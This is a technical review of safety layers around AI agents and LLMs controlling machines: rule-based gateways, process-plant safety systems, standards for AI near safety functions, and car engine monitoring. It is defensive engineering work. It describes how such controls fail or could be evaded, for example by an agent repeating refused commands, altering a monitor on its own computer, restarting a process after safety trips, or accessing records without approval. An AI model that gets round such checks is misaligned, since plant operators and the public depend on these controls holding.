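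A robot can also do harm by stopping in the wrong place. When it parks in front of an emergency exit, its speed is zero and its motors exert no force, which a firmware check would normally treat as safe. In covert surveillance, the robot can drive slowly and carefully through a building, and the danger lies in the purpose of the drive. When a child has swallowed a pill, the harm may come from the robot doing nothing, so a lower layer has no command to block.

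Engineers can move the checks for some of these hazards out of the model if they know about the hazards in advance. They can mark exits on the map as places where the robot must not wait, or tag every sharp tool so that a simple reader recognises it. The drives will detect that a box is too heavy, but only once the robot starts to lift it, and by then the box may already be sliding. The model is still needed for objects and situations that nobody listed.

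If RoboGuard's failure rate under attack applied to dangerous handovers, one in 40 would get through, however good the brakes and light curtains were. A human supervisor would review commands more slowly than a second model, but does not share the first model's training. In the factory cell, the supervisor would need to approve only the few commands that involve handing someone an unfamiliar object.

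## Measurements of fixed-rule checks in orchestration software and gateways

A few lines of ordinary code can detect many dangerous commands, such as one to open a valve to 140 percent or to move a robot faster than its permitted maximum. These commands are wrong whatever the model's reason for issuing them. A fixed-rule check compares each command with written rules, without using a language model. It always gives the same answer for the same command and recorded circumstances, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a model that reviews plans.

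### How a rule decides

A fixed-rule check intercepts a tool call before it runs. It compares the function's name, its arguments and the recorded state of the system with the rules, then allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a person. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a simple version that protects a developer's computer from the AI agents running on it. This version lets an agent read project files, refuses access to stored login keys, and requires the developer's approval before the agent installs system software.

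A rule for a machine usually needs numbers too. Suppose an LLM sets a water tank's inlet valve with calls such as `set_inlet(position=48)`, where `position` is how far the valve is open, in percent. An engineer might allow a new position p only if it passes three tests.

| Part of the rule | Test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Range limit | 0 ≤ p ≤ 70 | Above 70, more water enters than the outlet can carry away |
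| Rate limit | p − m ≤ 10, where m is the lowest position measured in the last 60 seconds | A sudden inflow would stir up sediment |
| Precondition | A switch on the outlet valve has reported it open within the last 2 seconds | With the outlet closed, the tank would overflow |

The valve has been at 40 for some time when the model sends a command for 48. All three tests pass, and the valve opens to 48. Twenty seconds later the model sends a command for 55. This is within the range but 15 points above m, the lowest position of the last minute, so the check rejects it and returns the reason. If the model repeats the command 50 seconds later, m is 48 and the check allows it. A command for 80 fails at any time.

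The rate limit has to cover a period of time. If the rule were "at most 10 points per call", the model could go from 40 to 70 in three calls within a few seconds. The check therefore needs a history of positions, which some rule languages handle poorly. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system whose rules are written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. Datalog has no built-in support for time, so a rate limit needs extra bookkeeping with timestamps.

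The wording of the precondition matters if the switch fails and sends nothing. A rule that refuses the call while the outlet is closed would let it through, because there is no record of a closed outlet, whereas a rule that refuses the call until the outlet is open would stop it. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) make this distinction in *NOMOS*, which describes a system that turns a company's written policy into rules for an AI agent. They prefer the second form for confirmations and authorisations.

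NOMOS also accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's statements. Under such a restriction, the model could not meet the precondition by writing that the outlet is open. A person's approval covers only one attempt. In one test, a customer confirmed a booking, the booking failed because of a formatting error, and NOMOS refused the agent's second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation. In a plant, this limit would stop a model from using an operator's approval of one valve movement to make another.

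This kind of check acts only when a command arrives. If the outlet closes a minute after the check has approved position 48, the tank keeps filling and there is no new command to refuse. Preventing this requires something that monitors the tank continuously, such as a float switch that closes the inlet when the water gets too high.

### Time and cost

Fixed rules run so fast that their running time hardly matters. If a software check includes a language model, the model is usually the slowest part. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) uses fast tests for most decisions and sends only the doubtful ones to a model. The table compares its measurements with those of the rule-based systems.

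| System | What makes the decision | Time |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS (Yu and colleagues) | Written rules | 3 microseconds per decision on average |
| FORGE (Palumbo and colleagues) | Written rules | 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor and 0.72 at the agent's end, both medians with 32 agents |
| AgentWall (Aravind) | Written rules | 0.2 milliseconds on average over 14 test calls |
| Agent-Sentry, early stages | A trained classifier and a list of known values | Under 10 milliseconds per task |
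| Agent-Sentry, last stage | A language model | 1.2 seconds per call on average |

For comparison, Yu and colleagues built a verifier, based on another group's design, in which a language model reads the whole conversation before each change to the database. It needed 347 model calls over 250 simulated customer conversations, and the average conversation took 37.1 seconds, compared with 21.3 seconds with fixed rules. Task success did not differ significantly between the two methods, but it was well below that of fixed rules when the verifier ran on a local model.

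A gripper moving at 1 metre per second covers less than a millimetre in 0.72 milliseconds, so a rule check would use almost none of the time available for braking. However, a braking deadline has to allow for the longest possible delay, rather than the average or median. An ordinary computer that also runs other programs may occasionally delay a check by much more than the median.

The same caution applies to Sequeira and Iqbal's average delay of 0.073 seconds per task, which was low because only 3.1 percent of decisions needed their model judge. At that rate, the factory cell with 5,000 commands a day would make 155 model calls and wait about 3 minutes in total, compared with 100 minutes if a model reviewed every command. But each of those 155 commands would still wait 1.2 seconds, so this method is suitable only for approving movements before they start.

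The 3.1 percent also depends on a classifier that the researchers trained on thousands of earlier runs. When they replaced it with hand-defined tests, the share of decisions that needed the model rose to 31 percent, and the system wrongly blocked 10.7 percent of legitimate tasks, up from 3.6 percent. Both versions rely on the agent's own model to report where each argument came from. The software checks these reports against the source text, but the researchers acknowledge that this only reduces the dependence on the model.

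An agent's response to a refusal can add more running time and expense than the check itself. In customer-service tests of FORGE, average running time rose by less than 7 percent and the cost of model calls by less than 4 percent. Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on a group of agents that need a supervisor's approval before searching drug-safety records. These agents often tried without approval, were refused, asked for approval and tried again, so an average run took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4 and cost 7.1 cents instead of 5.9. FORGE prevented all unapproved access to the records, which had occurred 40 times in 15 runs without it.

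Besides being faster, rules are more dependable than models when a decision depends on comparing numbers. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 160 database changes that handwritten rules had already classified. Its classifications differed from the rules' in 77 cases. In 30 of these, the model was wrong about facts in the record. For example, it classified bookings made 23 hours earlier as past a 24-hour cancellation deadline. The rules were wrong in three cases, and most of the others depended on how the policy was interpreted. A model could make similar factual mistakes about valve positions.

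### When blocking a bad call helps the task

In some settings, safety checks increase the number of tasks an agent completes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four fixed rules on an agent that handles requests from simulated airline customers. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. With the rules, its success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent over 50 tasks with five attempts each. A repetition with 15 attempts per task gave almost the same improvement.

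The rules helped because the airline's software accepted any properly formed call, even one that broke company policy. An agent could cancel a ticket that the customer had no right to cancel, see no error message and report success. Such silent errors made up 78 percent of the failures. With the rules in place, the agent received a refusal and a reason before the call took effect, and could try something else. Most of the improvement came from the tasks in which a rule refused a call. Success on those rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent, while the change on the remaining tasks was small enough to be due to chance.

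A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent with the same rules, but Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once. They also wrote and tested the rules on the same 50 tasks, so the benefit on new tasks may be smaller.

The rules did not help in a simulated shop whose software already rejected forbidden calls. The success rate fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent, though the difference could be due to chance. One faulty rule blocked corrected calls that the software would have accepted. Reddy and colleagues recommend leaving out a rule when the tool already enforces it.

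A valve controller that accepts any number from 0 to 100 is like the airline, because it will carry out a harmful instruction. A motor drive that rejects speeds above its own limit is like the shop. A separate rule that repeats the drive's limit won't help the robot finish more tasks, but the recommendation to leave it out does not carry over to safety. If someone enters the wrong limit in the drive, a separate rule with the right one can still block the command.

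The four rules also varied widely in quality. The rule about cancellations refused 161 calls across the tests, all correctly, and accounted for most of the improvement. The rule about baggage refused 42 calls, only two of them correctly. A correct refusal did not always lead to success. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. A robot on a production line that kept repeating a refused command would stand still until someone noticed.

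Designers of office software often prefer a missed violation to an agent that gets stuck. If one of Reddy and colleagues' rules crashes, their system lets the call through. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a check that combines code with a small decision model and allows an agent two revisions of a rejected database change. The next proposal then goes through unchecked to keep the agent from getting stuck. Under that rule, a model that controlled the tank could open the valve to 80 by repeating the command. A machine's check should normally block commands when it crashes, and should never allow a command because it has been repeated. But commands that make the machine safer, such as closing the tank's inlet, should get through even when the check is not working.

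### Mistakes in the rules

A fixed-rule check enforces a rule even when the rule is badly written. In Aravind's test of 14 commands, AgentWall's one mistake was to block the deletion of a temporary folder when it should have asked the user first. The cause was a rule against deleting the whole disk, which matched any path that began with a slash.

Mistakes become more common when a language model writes the rules. Yu and colleagues had a model translate an airline's policy and a shop's policy into rules, five times each. Simple automatic tests showed that 37 percent of the airline rules and 13 percent of the shop rules were defective. In a separate experiment without these tests, more than half of the final rules in each set could never have worked.

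One of the shop's rules required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the tools for identifying customers, so the agent could not have done anything. An engineer could easily make the same mistake with the tank by writing a rule that blocks every valve command until the outlet is open, because the rule would also block the command to open the outlet.

In another rule, the model reversed the meaning of a telephone company's policy. The policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations and counting the calls the rule would have refused in successful ones, which came to 47 of 49. A plant could do the same with several months of logged operator commands before switching on a new rule.

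Even correct rules can also prevent useful work. To stop attackers from redirecting an agent, NOMOS blocks many actions whose target the user has not named. In travel booking, completed tasks fell only from 75 to 70 percent without any attack. In an office chat program, they fell from 90.5 to 14.3 percent because the agent's job was to act on links and names it found in messages. In similar tests, FORGE reduced successful attacks on an office agent from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, but completed tasks fell from 83.7 to 62.5 percent.

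The difference between travel booking and office chat suggests that such a rule would suit machines when an operator can easily name what the model may act on, such as a valve it may adjust. A robot that sorts parts has to act on whatever its camera finds in the bin, so a rule that allowed only named objects would stop most of its work. Limits on where the arm may go and how fast would be more practical for that robot.

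Finally, rules cover only the hazards that their authors foresaw. With NOMOS, the share of the shop agent's database changes that violated policy fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent, and about half of the remaining violations concerned two requirements for which it had no rule. In simulated attacks on a bank customer, NOMOS refused every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 cases, the agent sent an unrequested payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the rules allowed. Similarly, the tank's three tests would allow a model to open the valve from 40 to 50, close it again and repeat this all day, which would wear out the valve.

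### Where the check runs

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) shows that a check can evaluate only the actions that cross its position, and that no single position combines broad coverage with a detailed understanding of each action. Similarly, FORGE, by Palumbo and colleagues, formally guarantees that no rule-breaking action will take place, provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant action and the facts it receives are true.

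Both conditions are hard to guarantee on the agent's own computer. FORGE's interception code runs inside the agent's program, so the guarantee does not cover rules that let the agent alter the monitor. AgentWall runs on the same computer as the agent, and Aravind does not claim it can withstand an attacker who controls that computer. A full disk or a faulty update could also disable the check while another program on the same network kept sending commands to the machine.

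The first condition becomes much easier to meet if the gateway is a separate device and the machine accepts commands from nowhere else. Engineers then have to verify the machine's connections and settings instead of finding every route through the agent's software. Process plants use one-way and brokered connections for similar reasons. An attacker or a model that takes over the agent's computer can still send bad commands, but it cannot switch off the rules unless it can also change the gateway's settings. The stress test from reliability theory assigns a PFD of 1 to every layer that the model can influence, so under that test a separate gateway may still provide some protection, while one on the agent's computer provides none.

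Even on a separate device, the gateway needs its own connection to the switch on the outlet valve to meet the second condition. If it relies on the agent's software to report whether the outlet is open, a false report will cause the same error as before. The position and the time of each movement should also come from the valve or from the gateway's own records.

Moving the check to the gateway also separates it from the conversation. The gateway can still enforce limits on range and rate, but rules such as "only if the operator asked for this change" become hard to enforce because the gateway would have to rely on the agent's account of what the operator said. A button or screen connected directly to the gateway would let the operator approve a movement without going through the model.

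Most of the measurements in this section came from simulated office work and customer service, where a wrong booking can often be reversed and a one-second delay hardly matters. None came from a physical machine. Checking a range limit should take about as little time for a valve as for a database, but the network would add delay. In the ROSClaw robot tests, network delay was sometimes far longer than any of these rule checks.

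A separate gateway also adds a device that can fail, and when it does, no commands reach the machine. Designers have to choose what the machine does in that case. A spring can close the tank's inlet valve when the signal disappears, whereas a valve that supplies cooling water may need to open.

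## Practice in process plants: separate control and safety systems

A float switch that closes a tank's inlet when the water gets too high works without the gateway, the agent or the control software. Chemical plants, refineries and gas plants apply the same idea on a large scale. One system runs the process, and a separate safety instrumented system (SIS) shuts the process down when a measurement passes a limit. The SIS has its own sensors, valves and logic solver. The logic solver is usually a safety PLC, a programmable industrial controller built and certified to run safety functions.

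IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, shows a plant's protection as nested layers around the process. Ed Marszal, who helps to write the standard, explains the layers in a January 2025 episode of the Kenexis podcast. The ordinary control system is closest to the process and keeps temperatures, flows and pressures at their setpoints, or target values, while operators supervise it. The next layers prevent an accident when the process gets out of control: alarms that prompt an operator to act, the SIS, and mechanical devices such as relief valves. Further out, equipment such as water curtains reduces the harm from a release, and the plant and community fire brigades are the last resort.

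### A bad setpoint, layer by layer

Suppose an LLM adjusts the setpoints in a plant. One gas vessel in the plant normally runs at 8 bar and has a design pressure of 12 bar. The LLM takes a figure of 14 bar from the data sheet of a stronger vessel and writes it as the new setpoint. The controller then closes the outlet valve to raise the pressure. Gas keeps flowing in, and the pressure climbs by 0.2 bar a minute.

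| Layer | When it acts | What it does | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint limit in the control system | At once | Refuses any setpoint above 9 bar | Nobody set the limit, or the LLM can change it |
| Alarm and operator | At 9.5 bar, after 7.5 minutes | The operator restores the old setpoint | The operator trusts the LLM or is busy with other alarms |
| SIS | At 11 bar, after 15 minutes | Closes a separate valve on the inlet | The valve sticks, or a technician left the function in bypass |
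| Relief valve | At 12 bar, after 20 minutes | Opens and sends gas to the flare, which burns it | Deposits block it, or it is too small |
| Containment and emergency response | After a leak | Limits the spread of gas and fire | The release is larger than the designers assumed |

Only the setpoint limit checks the command. The automatic layers below it respond to the pressure, so they work the same way whether the cause is an LLM, a typing error or a stuck outlet valve.

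There is much more time for a check than with a robot. A model that takes 1.2 seconds per review could check the setpoint hundreds of times before the SIS acts. In a slow process, therefore, the main objection to using a model as the last check is that it may fail together with the model that issued the command.

### How much credit the control system can earn

The first two safeguards in the table are in the control system. Under the current edition of IEC 61511, engineers may claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for a protection layer in that system, unless they design the system to the same standard as an SIS.

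The standard also lets engineers count at most two protection layers that run through the control system in one accident scenario. They may count two if the cause lies elsewhere, such as a failed pump, but only one if a fault in the control system is the cause. Marszal explains that two layers with separate sensors, outputs and circuit cards can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, even if they share a processor. A third layer would not raise the factor to 1,000, because the processor fails too often.

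Suppose the LLM writes a dangerous setpoint once a year. The setpoint limit, the alarm and the relief valve each fail one time in ten, and the SIS fails one time in 100. Multiplying these four probabilities gives one overpressure every 100,000 years. But if the bad setpoint counts as a fault in the control system, engineers may count only one of the limit and the alarm, which gives one overpressure every 10,000 years.

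The rule does not specify how to classify an LLM. Engineers should count its errors as control system faults unless they can show that it has no access to the limits and alarms. An LLM on its own server might look like an outside cause, similar to the pump, but with broad access to the control system it might be able to change an alarm limit, which a failed pump cannot do.

Replacing the operator would remove another layer. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports that Honeywell launched a product for autonomous control room operations at the petrochemical company Borouge International in June 2026. If the model that wrote the setpoint in the example also responded to the alarms, the alarm should not count as an independent layer. If the setpoint limit did not count either, the estimate would worsen to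 one overpressure in 1,000 years.

Engineers are also not allowed to assume that an ordinary control system has a rate of dangerous failures below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one in 11 years, according to another Kenexis episode. An AI model that writes a setpoint every five minutes would reach this rate if one setpoint in 1.2 million were dangerous. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher, engineers would need 3.6 million setpoints without a dangerous one, which would take 34 years of operation. They could test that many much faster in a simulator, but only in the situations that its designers included.

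### What the standard requires of separation

The current version of the standard's main part is the 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026). The first edition (IEC, 2003) already required the control system to be separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the SIS. The two systems may exchange operating information, and they may even share a device as long as a failure of the control system does not affect the safety function.

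Sharing a sensor is risky because one fault can both cause the danger and disable the protection. Suppose the controller and the SIS use the same pressure transmitter, and it starts to read 4 bar too low. The controller raises the true pressure to 12 bar to bring the reading back to 8, and the SIS does not trip because it also receives a reading of 8. The standard forbids such sharing unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

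Separate devices can still fail for the same reason. Marszal gives the example of two flow sensors on the same pipe. Each has its own connection to the pipe, but dirty fluid can plug both connections at once. Under the standard, a backup controller on standby also does not count as independent of the main one, because the two share components such as firmware and the backup takes over only if the system detects that the main controller has failed. A second server running the same AI model would likewise not be independent of the first.

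Several other requirements in the first edition are useful against an AI model that repeats a refused command. After a trip, the SIS must normally keep the process in the safe state until someone resets it. Operators must also normally have a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that works the valves without the logic solver. But if the LLM can send the reset signal, it can restart the process after every trip, so the reset should be a physical button or a command that the LLM's network cannot carry.

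### Separate or integrated platforms

Plants differ in how far they separate the two systems. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes four arrangements for the logic solvers.

| Arrangement | What the control system and the SIS share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing, and the equipment often comes from different suppliers |
| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network and sometimes an engineering workstation, the computer on which engineers change the programs |
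| Common | The same logic solver, sometimes with the same processor |

Suppliers argue for closer integration mainly on grounds of cost and flexibility. ABB, which sells a combined platform, says engineers can move signals and functions between control and safety during a project without materially changing the design. A plant with separate systems has to decide how to divide those signals and functions many months earlier, when it orders the equipment.

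There is also a technical argument for integrated systems. Buyers of two separate systems often assume that different suppliers will have made different mistakes, whereas the supplier of an integrated system has to address shared faults explicitly. It typically does this by using different hardware and software for the two parts, and an outside body certifies the result. The experiments on separately written programs support part of this argument, since different teams often made the same mistakes.

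The 61508 Association warns that when control and safety systems are integrated, the same team may design, change and maintain both, and that cyber risk increases with integration. It also says independence is harder to demonstrate when control and safety programs run in one controller. Such shared arrangements were still few in 2017, while integrated ones were becoming more prevalent.

An AI agent makes these objections stronger. Engineers may give an agent access to the engineering workstation so that it can tune controllers or write control programs. If the safety system shares that workstation, only passwords and software permissions would separate the agent from the safety logic. Attackers got into a plant's safety controller in 2017, so the risk is real. An integrated system can still be a reasonable choice if the agent works on another computer and a physical key switch blocks changes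 to the safety program.

### What a rated safety function costs

A separate safety system adds equipment costs. The first edition of IEC 61511 generally requires a SIL 2 function to keep working if one sensor or valve fails, and a SIL 3 function to keep working if two fail. Protecting the vessel at SIL 2 would therefore take two pressure transmitters and two shut-off valves. The standard allows one fewer of each if the plant has enough experience with the devices and protects their settings, and the 2016 edition relaxed some of these redundancy requirements.

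Testing takes time and can reduce protection. Suppose the shut-off valve sticks once in 50 years on average, and technicians bypass the safety function for eight hours during each test. More frequent tests find a stuck valve sooner, but they also leave the vessel unprotected more often.

| Tests per year | Unavailable because of a hidden fault | Unavailable because of testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
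| 1 | 1.00% | 0.09% | 1.09% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 0.37% | 0.62% |
| 12 | 0.08% | 1.10% | 1.18% |

In this example, monthly tests are slightly worse than annual ones. The plant could add temporary protection during tests, such as an operator who watches the pressure and is ready to use a manual valve, but that takes staff time. The first edition also requires protection during repairs. If a function depends on a single device and that device fails, the plant must shut down or provide at least the same risk reduction by other means until the repair is complete.

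Spurious trips can also be costly, and the standard requires engineers to specify how many they will tolerate. Marszal gives the example of a fired heater, which burns gas to heat a liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst, so the SIS puts out the flame when the flow is low. Before relighting it, the operators have to purge the firebox, and the interruption can spoil the product or force them to restart other equipment.

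The tubes may survive for minutes, hours or days without flow. Some companies therefore delay the trip and have the control system turn the flame down to a minimum first. If the flow returns in time, the heater stays lit. An AI model could take actions like this without weakening the protection, provided the SIS still shuts the heater down before the tubes overheat.

Change control is the burden that matters most for AI. Engineers change the control system far more often than the SIS, and the 61508 Association recommends separate documents and test procedures for the safety side, and preferably a separate team. When the two systems are separate, engineers do not normally have to revalidate the SIS after changing the control system. If a company put an AI model inside the SIS, it would have to revalidate the SIS for every new version of the model.

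Even with full separation, a model update can affect the SIS. The safety specification has to state what could trigger each function and how often. If engineers assumed one dangerous setpoint every ten years and a new model produces one a month, accidents that the SIS fails to stop will become 120 times as frequent, even though nobody has changed the SIS. Its rating, calculated for rare demands, will also no longer apply. A plant should count how often the AI triggers alarms and trips, and review the safety calculation when the rate rises.

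### AI that has controlled plants directly

An early example of direct AI control comes from Google's data centres. In 2016, Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to the operators. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the companies let the AI control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how this direct control worked.

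Every five minutes, the AI received readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system discarded actions in which it had low confidence. A check in the cloud then compared the best remaining action with the operators' list of safety constraints. The data centre's local control system checked the action again, against its own constraints, before carrying it out. If the AI violated a constraint, the system switched to a neutral state. Operators could return to conventional rules at any time.

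The local check protected against a corrupted message or a fault in the cloud software, neither of which could change the local constraints. It gave less protection against a hazard that was missing from both lists. The designers reduced this risk by restricting the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, which sacrificed some energy savings. The savings still rose from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent after nine months.

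A gas plant can release poisonous or explosive gas, which is a more serious hazard than the loss of servers in an overheated data centre. Yokogawa (2025), a supplier of control systems, reports that several AI agents now directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process uses liquid amine to remove hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. The agents learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) on a simulator of the plant. Yokogawa then connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions would still apply, and extended their control in three phases.

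Yokogawa, the supplier, reports early results of 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam use, about 5 percent less electricity use, and far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation is still under way. These results are good evidence that AI can run part of a hazardous plant on top of conventional protection, but weak evidence of how safe the AI is. Neither Yokogawa nor Gamble and Gao report how often a lower layer had to stop the AI, the figure a safety engineer would need.

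Both systems were also built for a single process and act within it. A general LLM agent can do much more, such as read a manual, write a program or call a tool that its operators forgot to remove. Good results from a specialised controller therefore do not transfer to an LLM with wide access, even if both write to the same setpoint.

### The guidance of December 2025

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and agencies from six other countries warn in joint guidance that LLMs may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false data. They conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies based this conclusion on their judgement rather than on a measured error rate.

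The guidance's preferred arrangement is for the plant to send data out to the AI, directly or through an intermediary called a broker, without giving the AI permanent access to the plant's network. An attacker who takes over the AI then has no permanent route to the controllers. But an outbound connection can't carry setpoints back to the plant, so either an operator has to enter the AI's recommendation or the plant needs a separate, tightly controlled inbound connection, such as a gateway that accepts only a few setpoints within fixed ranges.

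The agencies recommend limiting active control by AI unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Human review is hard to sustain if the AI acts often. A system that proposes a change every five minutes makes 288 proposals a day, and reviewing each for two minutes would take 9.6 hours. Google's operators asked for automatic control for a similar reason. Letting the AI make small changes within fixed limits and requiring approval for anything larger may work better.

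The guidance also calls for a fallback to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for switching. The AI may fail when conditions are already abnormal, so the conventional controller must be able to take over from an unusual state, like the simple controller in a Simplex system. Manual control requires skilled operators, and the guidance warns that operators who rely on AI every day may lose their skills. Regular shifts without the AI would keep them in practice and test the fallback.

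### How the standards grade AI near safety functions

The most detailed classification of these uses is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the international standards bodies. It grades an AI system by its role and, separately, by how well engineers can verify it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. The examples in the last column apply the roles to the vessel.

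| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make automatic decisions for its function | A model decides when to close the SIS valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without such decisions | A model looks for faults in the SIS sensors |
| B1 | Helps only in development, but the resulting function can decide automatically | Engineers use a model to create the trip logic |
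| B2 | Helps only in development, without automatic decisions | A model searches the design documents for contradictions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An LLM's setpoints change how often the SIS has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and control of the AI's behaviour | An LLM writes maintenance summaries from exported data |

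The other scale has three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, such as extra testing, to cover gaps in those standards. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. According to TR 5469, deep learning models will probably fall mostly into Class II or III. An LLM that accepts free text would be hard to place in Class II.

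The LLM that writes setpoints is outside the SIS, but it can still fall under level C, because TR 5469 gives a change in the demand rate as its example of that level. For Class III technology, TR 5469 gives no sufficient set of methods at any level from A1 to C. That leaves only level D, where existing safety standards apply to the system around the AI. To reach level D, engineers would have to prevent the LLM from affecting how often the SIS acts, for instance with a setpoint limit that the LLM cannot change. Such a limit counts for a factor of at most 10 in the risk calculation, but under this scheme it could determine whether the LLM may write setpoints at all.

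Such a limit can also be too strict. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can make an AI controller behave like the limiter, which removes the benefit of using AI. A range of 7.9 to 8.1 bar would keep the vessel safe but leave the LLM almost nothing to improve. The report suggests control barrier functions as a less restrictive option for systems that respond slowly. Another option it suggests is a conventional backup controller.

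TR 5469 only gives guidance, so a plant cannot claim to comply with it as it would with a standard. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will contain requirements. The British standards body BSI says existing general safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will cover AI inside safety functions, AI as a tool for developing them, and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. Engineers are to use it together with the existing standards.

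The specification was still in development in 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* entered the work programme in May 2024. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change, so the final grades may not match those in TR 5469.

### Hazards that nobody listed

TR 5469 uses the IEC 61508 definition of a safety function, which achieves or maintains a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". Engineers identify these events by going through the plant and asking what could go wrong at each point. The vessel has an SIS because they identified overpressure as a hazard. The good record of SISs is therefore evidence of how well they handle dangers that people foresaw, in plants where operators and conventional controllers caused most of the demands on them.

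An AI model may cause unfamiliar hazards. It could keep every setpoint within its limits and still choose a combination of temperature, flow and composition that no operator has tried, which might slowly corrode a pipe or produce an unstable by-product. The pressure would exceed its limit only late, if at all. The AI at Google's data centres surprised its operators by finding new ways to save energy, and the same ability could lead a model to settings that are hazardous in ways operators have not seen before.

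AI can also make simultaneous events much more likely. The first edition of IEC 61511 requires engineers to identify states that are safe individually but dangerous together, such as several vessels releasing gas to one flare. Suppose five reactors can each empty into a shared emergency tank with room for the contents of two. If emergencies in the reactors are independent, three reactors are very unlikely to need the tank in the same hour. But an LLM that misreads one document could send the same wrong setpoint to all five. Each reactor's safety function would then empty it into the tank as designed, and the tank would overflow.

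A gateway rule could prevent this particular accident by letting the LLM change only one reactor's setpoints at a time and making it wait until that reactor has settled before changing the next one's.

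## Practice in cars: monitoring the computer that drives

A refinery can afford a second set of sensors, valves and controllers, but carmakers have tighter budgets, so they often build a monitor into the computer it monitors. Engine control is the classic example. In older cars, a cable connected the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the flap that lets air into the engine. In newer cars, a computer reads the pedal and moves the flap with a motor, so a computer fault could make the car speed up by itself.

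### The three levels of E-Gas

German carmakers dealt with this danger through a shared monitoring concept called E-Gas, after the German term for an electronic accelerator. *Savvy* (Shoker, Yasmin and Esteves-Verissimo, 2024) groups E-Gas with the Simplex architecture as an early safety-first design.

| Level | What it does | Faults it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computes the torque the driver wants and controls the engine | Broken sensors and motors, for example when the pedal's two sensors disagree |
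| 2 | Recomputes the permitted torque with a simpler program and compares it with the torque the engine produces | Programming errors and corrupted values in level 1 |
| 3 | Tests the processor with the help of a separate monitoring chip | A frozen or faulty processor, which could defeat levels 1 and 2 together |

Level 2 can be simple because it only has to calculate the highest torque that the pedal position could justify, not run the engine well. But it runs on the same processor as level 1, so a processor fault could corrupt both results in the same way. The monitoring chip therefore keeps sending the processor small test calculations and checks that the right result comes back within a time window. If the results are wrong or late several times, the chip switches off the circuit that drives the throttle motor, and a spring moves the flap almost shut.

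The comparison in level 2 typically runs every few tens of milliseconds, and the system reacts only after several bad results, so that one faulty reading doesn't cut the engine. Suppose detection and reaction take half a second in total, and the fault makes the car accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. The car then gains 1.5 metres per second, or about 5 kilometres per hour, which most drivers can handle with the brake.

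E-Gas relies on two conditions that no longer hold when an AI model drives. Level 2 can infer what the driver wants from the pedal, and the driver can still steer and brake after the engine loses power. If a model requests the torque instead, level 2 can confirm that the engine delivers it, but this check would pass even if that torque sent the car into a wall.

### Integrity levels and how to split them

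ISO 26262, the automotive version of IEC 61508, grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018), engineers score each hazardous event for severity (up to 3), exposure to the situation (up to 4) and how hard it is for the driver to avoid the harm (up to 3). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management (QM).

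A steering fault on a motorway might score 3 for severity and 4 for exposure. If most drivers could correct it with some effort, it scores 2 for controllability and gets ASIL C. With no driver, the controllability score rises to 3 and the fault gets ASIL D. Removing the driver therefore raises many requirements to the highest level, where the standard limits dangerous random hardware failures to about 10 per billion hours.

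Building everything to ASIL D is expensive, so the standard allows decomposition, in which engineers split a requirement between two elements that can each meet it alone. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, one ASIL C and one ASIL A, or one ASIL D and one QM. The two elements must be sufficiently independent, because the lower grades are justified only if one element still works when the other fails.

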